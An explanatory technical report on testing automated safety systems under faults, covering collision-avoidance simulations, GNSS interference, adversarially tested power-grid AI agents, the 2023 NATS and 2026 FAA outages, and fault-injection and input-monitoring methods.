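Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, simulated 72 encounters with 15 combinations of pilot delay and response. In one encounter, two aircraft, each flying at 120 knots, converged at 45 degrees. The pilots turned away as the guidance required, turned back when it cleared, and came into conflict again. With a delay of 14.5 seconds, including time to consult air traffic control, the aircraft zigzagged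 but got past each other. With a delay of only 4.5 seconds, they were still zigzagging five minutes after they should have passed. Computer scientists call this livelock, where processes keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks.

Adding sensor errors ended the livelock in seven of ten runs. In most of the combinations, sensor errors also reduced how often aircraft came closer than the well-clear standard allows. A simulation with perfect sensors can therefore make a system look worse as well as better.

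A human pilot would probably stop zigzagging, and a controller or right-of-way rules could settle who goes first. An autopilot that followed the guidance exactly would have no such way to stop. Anyone who wants to automate the pilot's response would need to solve this problem first.

### False collision alerts near Reagan airport

In the first week of March 2025, TCAS warned pilots near Washington's Reagan National Airport about aircraft that weren't there. In a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), two senior Democrats, citing an FAA briefing, report ten false instructions and three go-arounds. The FAA traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The agency had approved the system within certain frequency limits, and found that the Secret Service had operated it outside them.

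FlightGlobal reported that the acting head of the FAA, at a Senate hearing, confirmed Senator Ted Cruz's account that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology on the same radio band as TCAS, despite an FAA warning. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing on 1 March, the date Cruz gave. In the House letter, written after that hearing, House members still asked whether the system had been on for a test or because of a suspected drone. The FAA's finding about the source of the false alerts is therefore clearer than the reason the system was on.

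### Interference with satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation is much more common. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the aircraft loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the aircraft calculates a false position. The airline association IATA collects recorded flight data, and its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports 28 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56 in 2024 and a provisional 57 in 2025. Receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

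GNSS interference is concentrated in certain regions. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that it disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in their region. EASA (2026) lists 43 affected areas of airspace for the week to 25 November 2026, including those around Warsaw, Ankara and Bangkok.

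Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming and can mislead several systems at once. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) warns of corrupted ADS-B position broadcasts and false terrain warnings. Some crews have responded to a false "pull up" warning by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew may climb towards another aircraft while the more useful traffic alert is held back.

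TCAS is partly protected from interference because it measures the distance to other aircraft itself and uses air pressure for altitude. IATA still lists loss of TCAS as a possible result of interference, depending on the aircraft's equipment. ACAS Xa can also use satellite positions and ADS-B, but the NLR comparison included neither.

| Condition | Reported in service | In the NLR simulations |
|---|---|---|
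| Ordinary altitude, distance and direction errors | Yes | Yes |
| Late, weak or missing pilot response | Yes | Yes |
| Long loss of satellite signals | Yes | No |
| False aircraft | Yes, near Reagan airport | No |
| One false position in several systems | Yes | No |
| False terrain warning that outranks a traffic alert | Yes | No |

Stroeve regards the errors in these simulations as part of normal operation, and says a complete safety assessment must also consider extreme weather and faulty equipment. The same kind of model could represent false aircraft or false positions, but a low risk estimate from the existing runs is no evidence that either system would handle them.

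### Parameters nobody has measured

A more detailed model needs more parameters, and it can look more trustworthy than it is if their values are guesses. The remote pilot model has 26 adjustable parameters, or 40 when its behaviour varies at random, and researchers have measured few of them in real operations. Even for airline pilots, there is little data on how often a crew that ignored the first instruction obeys the next one.

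Leaving a parameter out of a model still amounts to guessing its value. If every simulated pilot obeys after five seconds, the simulation leaves out pilots who ignore advice, and radar data show that some do.

A better reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain numbers and checking which conclusions still hold. In the hardest set of encounters, the formula for unresponsive pilots gives a risk with TCAS of 0.9% if crews ignore 5% of instructions and 16% if they ignore 38%. The total risk is therefore very uncertain. The conclusion that pilots matter more than the choice of system is much safer, because it holds once crews ignore more than about 1% of instructions.

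The ranking of the two systems changes more easily. In the same set, ACAS Xa has the lower risk only if crews ignore fewer than about 4% of instructions. In straight encounters, the formula gives ACAS Xa the lower risk for any share of ignored instructions between 0% and 100%. So a regulator would learn more about which system is safer by measuring the mix of encounters and the rate of ignored instructions than by running the same simulation another million times.

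The analysis is harder with 40 parameters. Changing one at a time misses interactions between them. For example, a short delay causes livelock with perfect sensors but often not with imperfect ones. Testing every combination of three values per parameter would take about $10^{19}$ sets of runs, so testers try a random selection, then study the most influential parameters more closely. Stroeve and colleagues recommend a broad study of this kind for ACAS Xu because their own tests varied only a few settings.

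Sensitivity analysis doesn't show which values are true, and it can vary only what the model contains. The formula for pilots who ignore advice assumes that the two crews do so independently, so at 10% each, both ignore it in 1% of encounters. Interference with satellite navigation could make this assumption wrong. The FAA's guide to such interference, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots. Two crews flying through the same area may both have had a series of false warnings. If each crew still ignores 10% of instructions, but both do so together in 5% of encounters, the risk with TCAS in the hardest set rises from 1.9% to 5.7%. Varying $q$ alone would not reveal this increase.

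## Power-grid advice: surprise line failures and asking for help

Grid operators also need advice that still works when equipment fails. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE and its partners have run competitions, open to everyone, called Learning to Run a Power Network. Teams submit AI agents, and the organisers run them on a simulated grid that loses lines without notice. RTE wants assistants that advise a human operator, but in the contests the agents act alone, as Project Bluebird's agents did in their exam.

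### How one failed line can black out a city

Electricity spreads over all available paths, so when a line fails, its power shifts to the others almost at once. In an invented example, a city draws 240 megawatts through three lines. The lines are electrically alike, so each carries 80 megawatts, but line C can safely carry more than the others.

| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
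| Safe limit | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Normal operation | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Line A fails | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Line B overheats and disconnects | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Remedy after A fails: generate 40 megawatts inside the city | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Remedy after A fails: split the city's substation | 0 | 95 | 145 |

If nobody acts, line B disconnects, then line C, and the city loses power. Extra generation in the city prevents this but costs money. Splitting the substation, so that line B supplies some districts and line C the rest, costs almost nothing. But each group of districts then depends on a single line.

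*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the N-1 rule that operators follow, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or power station. In one example, a city could draw only 200 megawatts if the grid had to survive any line failure without corrective action. Operators check the rule by simulating failures in advance, but they now need to check it every 15 minutes instead of every three hours, which leaves too little time to simulate every failure. An agent that has already learned good responses might help.

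### A simulator with an opponent

The contests use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. Every five minutes of simulated time, the agent receives the complete state of the grid. It can then switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change generation, and Grid2Op calculates the new flows. The agent has over 70,000 possible switching actions. It can simulate an action before taking it, but it can't see future failures. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the run ends as soon as any customers lose power.

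The grid had 20 lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One of the 2020 contests also introduced an opponent, a program that disconnects one of ten lines for four hours, once a day at a random time. It chooses line $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\rho_i/\alpha_i}{\sum_j \rho_j/\alpha_j}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the line's current load as a share of its limit and $\alpha_i$ is its average load. The opponent therefore favours lines that are unusually busy. Dividing by the average stops it from picking the same few busy lines every time, which the teams could have predicted.

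Unlike the search for likely failures in ACAS X, this opponent doesn't account for how often lines fail in reality. In the simulation, each of the ten lines fails about every ten days, so the results don't estimate real-world blackout rates.

### How well the agents kept the power on

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reviews the 2020 contest with the opponent. Agents ran the grid for 24 separate weeks. For each week, they scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, 80 for finishing the week and up to 100 if they also cut running costs. Baidu's agent, which learned by trial and error, won with an average of 59, and Huawei's came second with 47. In nine of the weeks, mostly in winter, none of the top three agents lasted to the end, although at least seven of those weeks looked survivable.

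In one December week, Baidu's agent kept the grid running after the loss of a major line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some in combinations of up to five. Marot and colleagues note that human operators find it hard to analyse combinations of more than three. The same agent then failed after another attack that "a human could most probably have solved". An operator using it as an adviser would find its best advice hard to check and could not assume that it would handle simpler problems.

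Omnes and colleagues ran several agents with and without the opponent:

| Agent | Trained with the opponent? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first place | Yes | 71 | 61 |
| Huawei, second place | Yes | 64 | 52 |
| Third place | Yes | 74 | 45 |
| Earlier Baidu agent | No | 58 | 19 |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | No | 26 | 11 |

The earlier Baidu agent lost two-thirds of its score when it met the opponent, while the agents that had trained with the opponent lost 14% to 39%. This suggests that training with the opponent helped, but Omnes and colleagues warn that they had only one strong agent trained without it. The later teams could also build on earlier entries.

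An agent's score against the opponent doesn't show whether it kept the grid safe in advance or reacted quickly. Omnes and colleagues therefore simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step, before the agent could respond, and checked for overloads. Baidu's agent did best, but Huawei's was mostly no better than the simple reconnecting rule. Omnes and colleagues think such agents relied on correcting problems after they occurred. That is a weakness in an adviser, because a quick correction works only if the operator accepts it in time.

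### Points for asking for help

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of the 2021 contest, which rewarded agents for warning the operator before a failure. A warning counted if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. It also had to name one of three regions, and it earned fewer points if the region was wrong. An agent got 100 points for a week without a blackout and lost 200 for a blackout without a valid warning.

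Each agent had a limited budget, representing the operator's attention, to discourage needless warnings. Each warning used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. Warnings made up 30% of the total score and running the grid the rest.

The two best agents each finished 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging by the points, only one of these nine warnings seems to have named the right region, which is no better than guessing. The winner sent 0.63 warnings a day, or roughly 80 in all, so most were not followed by a blackout.

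The winner got no credit for three blackouts. In each, its last warning came just ten minutes before the end. Late warnings often followed the loss of a high-voltage line, when little time was left to act.

Marot and colleagues also tested simple warning rules on two other agents, neither of which finished any of 24 month-long scenarios. The better rule, which simulated possible line losses, gave valid warnings before 21 of the 24 blackouts for the agent that did nothing, but before only 13 for the agent that tried to solve problems. Failures are easier to predict when the agent does nothing, because an overload then nearly always leads to a blackout. A more capable agent fixes many overloads, so a warning system has to predict which ones it can't fix.

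The 2023 contest asked for warnings before a line failed. If an agent expected that it couldn't handle the loss of a particular line within the next hour, it could send an alert. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points for each attack:

| Outcome in the hour after the line is lost | Agent had sent an alert | Agent had not |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
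| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

If $p$ is the chance of a blackout after the line is lost, an alert earns $3p-1$ points on average, and staying silent earns $1-11p$. The alert is worthwhile when

$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{7}$$

An agent that aims only for alert points should warn whenever it estimates more than a 14% chance of a blackout. The rule gives more points for a blackout with an alert than for surviving without an alert, but a blackout also lowers the score for running the grid. According to RTE (2023), running the grid counted for 60% of the total score and alerts for 25%.

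The software company Artelys won the 2023 contest and describes its entry in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). Its agent scored 61 for alerts, against 49 and 47 for the next two. The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid and used more of the available renewable power, so Artelys won because of its alerts. But the scores don't separate missed alerts from needless ones.

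Researchers have also trained separate models to predict when an agent will fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) used about 40,000 failures by three agents. Its models predicted with 87% accuracy whether the grid was about to fail, up to 25 minutes ahead. But blackouts are rare in real grids, so if such a model checked the grid every five minutes and wrongly flagged 13% of safe moments, the operator would get about 37 false alerts a day.

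### Does an agent learn only the attack it trained on?

Agents in these contests may learn to beat the opponent without becoming robust in general, because the opponent attacked only ten of the 59 lines, always one at a time. For 2021, the organisers varied the timing of the attacks and made them last between two and eight hours, but the opponent still attacked the same ten lines.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, provide some evidence. They trained another program to find the most damaging line to disconnect. They then took the agent that had won the other 2020 contest, which had no opponent, and trained copies of it against different attackers. The table gives the average number of hours before a blackout, out of a maximum of 72:

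| Attacker in training | No attack | Random lines | Mostly busy lines | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Random lines | 62.2 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| Mostly busy lines | 64.7 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Learned attacker | 72.0 | 25.7 | 34.9 | 27.8 |

The results partly support the objection. Agents trained against random attacks did a little better against random attacks and attacks on busy lines, but not against the learned attacker. Agents trained against the learned attacker did better in every test, including those with attackers they had not trained against. So what agents learn can carry over to new attackers if the attacks they train on are hard enough.

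The 27.8 hours may overstate the agent's performance, because the agent had apparently trained against the same attacker. A fairer test would train a new attacker against the improved agent, because the new attacker might find different weak points. Pan and colleagues also excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

Baidu's agent was also tested against attacks on busy lines like those in the contest, but about every four hours instead of once a day. It survived the full three days when there were no attacks, but only 13 hours on average when there were. Training an agent on one kind of fault therefore doesn't guarantee that it can handle that fault when it happens more often.

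An agent's performance in calm conditions is also a poor guide to its robustness. Without attacks, the winner of the contest with no opponent scored 48, while the third-placed agent scored 3. When Pan and colleagues tested both against an attacker trained on a different agent, the winner's score fell to −23 and the other's to −7.

A separate track of the 2020 contest tested unfamiliar mixes of power sources. Agents trained on grids with 10% to 30% renewable energy. In the test, at least one agent finished each week that had 17% or 22% renewables. The seven weeks that nobody finished all had about 27% or 32%, though three of them looked impossible from the start. Conventional software came second without learning, by simulating a list of 200 substation changes.

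None of these tests involved losing several lines at once. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) comes closer. To imitate a spreading natural disaster, it uses an opponent that can act every five minutes and targets heavily loaded lines.

### AI4REALNET and corrupted measurements

The European project AI4REALNET extends this kind of testing to railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes the work up to September 2025. The project simulates power grids in Grid2Op, railways in Flatland and air traffic in BlueSky. Its test plan has 12 scenarios and 62 measures, including operators' workload and trust. Special programs simulate failures and cyberattacks, and the testers measure how much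 the system's performance drops and how well it recovers. CORDIS gives no test results.

The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, combines learned agents with a display for operators. Bessa's *AINETUS* (2026) lists functions that estimate uncertainty and predict when an agent will fail. The partners planned to integrate the parts at RTE in April 2026. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the software is now available worldwide.

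Simulated cyberattacks matter because the contests tested system faults but not degraded sensing, as the agents always knew the true state of the grid. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes to a learned agent's inputs led it to choose worse actions. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act calls for protection against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

In the three-line example, suppose line A has failed and line B carries 120 megawatts, but its meter reports 96. The agent detects no overload, so it neither acts nor warns anyone. Simulating its plan first doesn't help, because the simulation starts from the same false reading. To test for this, engineers keep the grid's true state, which determines when lines disconnect, separate from the corrupted version that the agent receives.

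Control rooms already check whether readings are physically consistent, which can expose some false ones. Here, lines B and C appear to deliver 216 megawatts to a city that uses 240, so at least one reading must be wrong. An attacker could defeat this check by also lowering the city's reported demand to 216, so the tests need to include several false readings that agree with each other as well as single errors.

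### From the contest to a control room

Pan and colleagues seem optimistic in arguing that their results should hold for real grids because the simulated ones are approaching a realistic size. Their main grid had 36 substations and the 2023 contest's had 118, while a national grid like France's has thousands. The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with each extra substation, so an agent that copes with 118 may not find good actions in a much larger grid.

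The simulated physics is also simpler. Grid2Op calculates the flows after the grid has settled, so a contest can't show whether voltage or frequency became unstable in the seconds after a fault. The 2023 contest partly addressed the wider problem by testing agents on a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on. The score of Artelys's agent fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after some retraining. The result is encouraging, but both grids were simulated, and the agent's designers knew a change was coming.

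In some ways the contests are harder than real operation. Agents couldn't cut off a few customers to save the rest of the grid, as operators can in an emergency. A situation that ended a contest run might therefore cause only a small, controlled outage on a real grid.

The largest gap in the contests is the lack of a human operator. The attention budget limits how often an agent can ask for help, but nobody responds to the requests. When an agent in the 2021 contest gave a perfect warning 35 minutes ahead, the simulated blackout still followed. The contests therefore can't show whether an operator could regain an understanding of the situation and find a solution in that time. Controllers face the same handover problem when an aid fails.

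*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) shows how an agent trained to act alone can instead advise an operator. The agent recommends several actions in under three seconds, shows their likely effects and leaves the choice to the operator, who still needs time to judge the options.

Testers could study the handover by taking the existing runs with the five blackouts that the 2021 winner warned of, restarting each at the moment of the warning, and giving control to experienced operators. One group would receive the warning and the other would not. Comparing how many blackouts each group prevented would measure how much the warnings help.

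## Two air traffic outages: testing for faults in shared systems

The grid contests cut power lines, but the agent's own software and data feeds always worked. In a real control room, both depend on shared systems such as flight-plan processors and telecommunications networks. In air traffic control, a flight-plan processor failed in the UK in 2023, and a telecommunications network failed in the United States in 2026. Both were conventional systems, and no source attributes either failure to AI. But an AI decision-support tool would rely on systems like these, however good its model is.

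### One flight plan stops the main system and its backup

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS lost the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an outside panel, traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its flight plan was valid. The failure went as follows:

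1. Eurocontrol's central system added extra waypoints (named points along the route) to the plan and sent it to NATS.
2. The NATS processor looked for the part of the route inside UK airspace. It found the entry point, then searched for the exit.
3. The first two candidates for the exit were missing from the airline's original plan, so the software rejected them.
4. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
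5. The software accepted DVL as the exit, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The processor raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected itself too.

This took about 20 seconds. Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. Controllers had stored data for the next four hours of flights, but this data slowly went out of date as aircraft changed speed, route or height. NATS therefore limited traffic, at first to 360 flights an hour and eventually to 30.

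| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both processors stop |
| 08:59 | An engineer first tries to restart the software |
| 11:00 | Limits on traffic begin |
| 11:47 | The on-call specialist arrives |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers hold their first call with the manufacturer |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

The failure disrupted travel for over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 who had their flights cancelled. The panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the shutdown did protect controllers from bad data.

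Restarting the processor didn't help because its message queue deleted a plan only after the processor had finished with it. Each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the queue sent the same plan again and the processor stopped again. The manufacturer understood this link and estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of hearing from NATS.

The restart came 1 hour 48 minutes after that first call. If NATS had called the manufacturer at 09:06, when it first contacted its own on-call specialist, the same work would have finished at 10:54, just before the traffic limits began. This estimate is a little optimistic, because the manufacturer said the NATS engineers' earlier checks had helped it rule out several causes.

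### Could a test have found it?

NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that testing before the system entered service could not reasonably have revealed the problem. The software had processed over 15 million flight plans without this case arising, so replaying old traffic would have missed it. Duplicate names alone weren't enough to cause the failure. The route also had to have one DVL before UK airspace and another just after it, and the original plan had to include only the first DVL and omit the exit point.

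But NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate names, and the manufacturer missed part of the logic when writing the code. This was a verification failure, because the software did not meet its written requirements. A tester who started from the requirement would have been much more likely to find the fault than one who replayed traffic. The panel lists four conditions for the failure, and four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations to test, although choosing the right four is much easier in hindsight.

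Engineers could have tested for this failure without guessing the trigger. They could have used any message to force a critical error in the main processor, and they would probably have seen the backup fail on the same message and the queue resend it after every restart.

The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review how it checks software, which systems should have backups with different software, and whether skilled engineers are on site when traffic is heavy. It also asked airlines, airports and air traffic controllers to rehearse major failures together. The regulator had audited none of the upgrades to this processor, largely because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. That judgement proved correct, but the panel asked the regulator to consider lost capacity too when deciding what to audit.

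The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel also disagreed with NATS about stopping the whole system because of one plan. NATS argued that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected. The manufacturer added that later messages may amend an earlier one, so losing a message can corrupt others. A compromise would be for the system to set aside the bad plan and any amendments to it, then alert staff, who can enter 60 plans an hour by hand and so could easily deal with one. The system would stop only if several plans failed within a few minutes.

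### A router installation halts departures across the United States

The American failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, three days after the FAA extended SMART nationwide. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page describes the halt to departures as a precaution after a technical problem.

According to the agency's account, reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026), a flood of messages destabilised old network equipment. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts arrived every four to five seconds, affecting 17 of the 22 en route centers. Investigators traced the messages to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network became stable once L3Harris blocked both sites, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

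The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. It counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reports disruption to more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

The parties disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) says it worked with the FAA and its hardware suppliers to identify and mitigate the problem, but their public explanations differ. Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports what Bedford and Duffy told Congress, and Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, gives the companies' versions:

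| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford, head of the FAA | After a failed attempt in October, a technician forced the installation through without knowing that the fibre line was faulty. A flood of signals followed on the backup copper line. |
| Duffy, Transportation Secretary | L3Harris misconfigured the router, which created a loop of data, and its technicians could not monitor the network properly. |
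| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. |
| HPE, which owns the new device's maker | The device is not a router, and it worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. |

L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer for a software change, and HPE says it isn't that manufacturer. According to Burke (2026), in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, Duffy had said earlier that the new routers kept working while old Cisco equipment failed. Cisco has not commented.

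These explanations differ more on who was to blame than on what happened. The outage may have required all three of a bad configuration, a faulty line and an old router that couldn't handle the result. Bedford told the House committee that three elements had to combine, and called this a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed.

L3Harris's earlier testing is also in dispute. The company cites years of exhaustive testing. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Department of Transportation asked its Inspector General to investigate possible misrepresentations about the testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and denied withholding test logs.

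The government has pointed out that 68 similar devices were installed without problems, but that is too few to rule out a rare fault. If each installation had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a flood, there would be a 93% chance of completing 68 without one. L3Harris plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, and at the same risk, that would cause three or four floods on average. In a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026), senators asked the FAA to pause the programme until it had independent validation, a proven switch to backup equipment and a procedure for undoing an installation.

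### Same logic, same input, same failure

The two British processors had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds. These protect against a fire or a broken cable, and NATS and the manufacturer said that hardware failure was the main thing the backup was for. They do nothing about a software error, because both processors ran the same program on the same plan. This is a common-cause failure, and a simple formula shows how much it matters:

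$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx p^2 + \beta p$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one processor fails on a given day, and $\beta$ is the share of failures that affect both. Suppose $p$ is one in 1,000. If all failures were independent, both processors would fail on one day in a million. If 10% of failures were shared, both would fail on about one day in 10,000, 100 times as often. Adding a third identical processor would barely change that rate.

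A backup with different software would help, and NATS already uses this approach for radio and radar. NATS considers the cost a major obstacle, and neither it nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that uses such a backup for flight plans. A second copy of a learned model gives no protection against a bad input, and a second model trained on the same recordings may fail in many of the same situations. A simpler fallback that uses different data is likely to be more independent, even if it is less accurate.

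In the American outage, radar and radio both became unstable because these separate services shared a network. According to Bedford, even the backup copper line carried the flood.

A tool that combines many data streams has a further problem, because it inherits the faults of every one. If each of $n$ streams is faulty for a share $q$ of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is faulty is

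$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

SMART uses over 200 streams. If each were independently faulty only 0.1% of the time, at least one would be faulty 18% of the time. Such a tool needs to work well with a few bad inputs because they would be routine.

Input streams that share a network fail together, so the tool might run perfectly for months and then lose 50 inputs at once. A test that removes one stream at a time would miss this. A log of SMART's inputs and forecasts from the afternoon of the November outage would be a useful test result.

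### Fault injection step by step

Fault injection looks for these weaknesses by causing faults on purpose.

**Testers list the dependencies** by tracing every input back to its origin, including the networks, clocks and queues it passes through. Two weather feeds with different names may come through the same relay. NATS wrote that keeping an up-to-date map of its systems was "effectively impossible" because they are so complex and change so often. The panel considered this a major finding, although NATS classed it as minor.

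**Choose a fault.** The sensor errors from the collision-avoidance tests are one source of ideas. For a data feed, five faults cover most of what can go wrong:

| Fault | How to inject it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cut the feed | The backup feed uses the same line |
| Delay | Hold every message for ten minutes | The tool treats old measurements as new |
| Stale values | Keep resending the last message | Nobody notices a frozen feed |
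| Plausible but wrong values | Move a storm 30 miles | The tool never compares its sources |
| Restart | Restart the tool with old messages still in the queue | The same message stops it again |

**Predict the response.** Before the test, the team writes down what should happen and how quickly.

**Testers should inject the fault into a replica.** The replica has to include the backups, queues and old equipment, since both outages involved connections between systems. Its size also matters, because a laboratory with three routers may absorb a flood of data that would overwhelm a national network.

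A fault test should check whether the system detected the fault and clearly alerted the user, whether the fallback worked, and whether everything recovered properly when the fault ended.

Testers can't try every combination of faults. With 20 possible faults there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the American outage apparently needed three things to go wrong. Simulating the consequences of faults directly is often more practical. For example, flooding one site with messages would show whether the flood spreads, whatever might cause it in reality.

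The fallback includes people and their equipment. During the British outage, NATS briefed airlines and airports through a telephone conference system that could not handle the demand. The panel thought realistic testing should have revealed this problem beforehand.

### A weather feed that freezes

In a made-up example, a planning tool receives the position and speed of storms every five minutes. At 14:00, a storm is 50 nautical miles from a busy route and approaching at 25 knots, so the tool correctly forecasts that the storm will close the route at 16:00. The testers then freeze the feed, so that a relay keeps sending the 14:00 message but stamps each copy with the current time.

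| Time | True distance of storm | Distance the tool receives | Forecast closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 50 miles | 50 miles | 16:00 |
| 14:30 | 37.5 miles | 50 miles | 16:30 |
| 15:00 | 25 miles | 50 miles | 17:00 |
| 15:30 | 12.5 miles | 50 miles | 17:30 |

The team predicted an alarm within ten minutes, but none sounds, because the messages arrive on time with current time stamps and 50 miles is an ordinary distance. The tool keeps forecasting that the storm is two hours away.

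Suppose flights take 90 minutes to reach the route and ten leave every hour. With good data, managers would stop sending flights that way at 14:30. With the frozen feed, they would continue, and if somebody noticed at 15:30, ten aircraft would already be on their way to a closed route. Controllers would still keep them apart, but would have to reroute them all around the storm at short notice.

Recovery can also go wrong. When the feed returns at 15:30, the storm appears to jump 37.5 miles in five minutes, a speed of 450 knots. If the tool filters out impossible movements, it will discard the first correct report it has received in 90 minutes.

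The testers should repeat the exercise with a freeze on a calm morning, several hours before any storm forms. The tool then keeps receiving "no storms", as it normally would on such a morning. This version is harder to detect and may do more harm, because the managers have no storm on their screens that might make them question the data.

### Checks that run in service

Some faults will get past any test, so the tool also needs to check its inputs while people are using it.

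*Time stamps* are the simplest check. The tool calculates the age of each measurement and warns the user if it exceeds a limit. A ten-minute limit would have caught the frozen storm at 14:10, but only if the relay had passed on the time of measurement and not just the time of sending. The limit depends on the data, since a wind forecast stays useful for longer than a storm's position. The tool can also check for repeated messages. An alarm triggered by three identical copies in a row would have gone off at 14:15, but it would also go off constantly in calm weather.

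*Cross-checks* compare sources that should agree. A second storm feed might normally differ from the first by a few miles, so the designers set the alarm to sound at a ten-mile difference. The real storm moves ten miles in 24 minutes, so the alarm sounds at 14:24, just in time. A cross-check shows that one source is wrong but not which one. It is also useless if both feeds come through the frozen relay, which is another reason to start with the list of dependencies.

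*Detection of unfamiliar inputs* is mainly for tools that learn from data. The monitor measures how far a new input lies from the training data and warns if it is too far away. Good monitors look at combinations, because each value can be normal by itself. Take the wind at two neighbouring heights, which usually rises and falls together with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. If $x$ and $y$ are the two winds, measured in standard deviations from their averages, the distance is

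$$D = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 + y^2 - 2\rho xy}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If both winds are 1.5 above average, $D$ is about 1.5, which is not unusual. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, $D$ is 6.7, and one of the readings is probably wrong.

This kind of monitor would not have caught the frozen storm, because a storm 50 miles away looks just like many in the training data. It also misses inputs that are only moderately unusual. Suppose a monitor checks the data every five minutes, its scores follow a bell curve, and unfamiliar inputs score two standard deviations higher on average than normal ones:

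| Normal inputs that trigger an alarm | False alarms per day | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 86% |
| 1% | 3 | 63% |
| 5% | 14 | 36% |

These figures are invented, but the models that predicted power-grid agents' failures were also wrong about one time in eight, even with thousands of failures to learn from. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder because, by definition, there are few or no examples of them.

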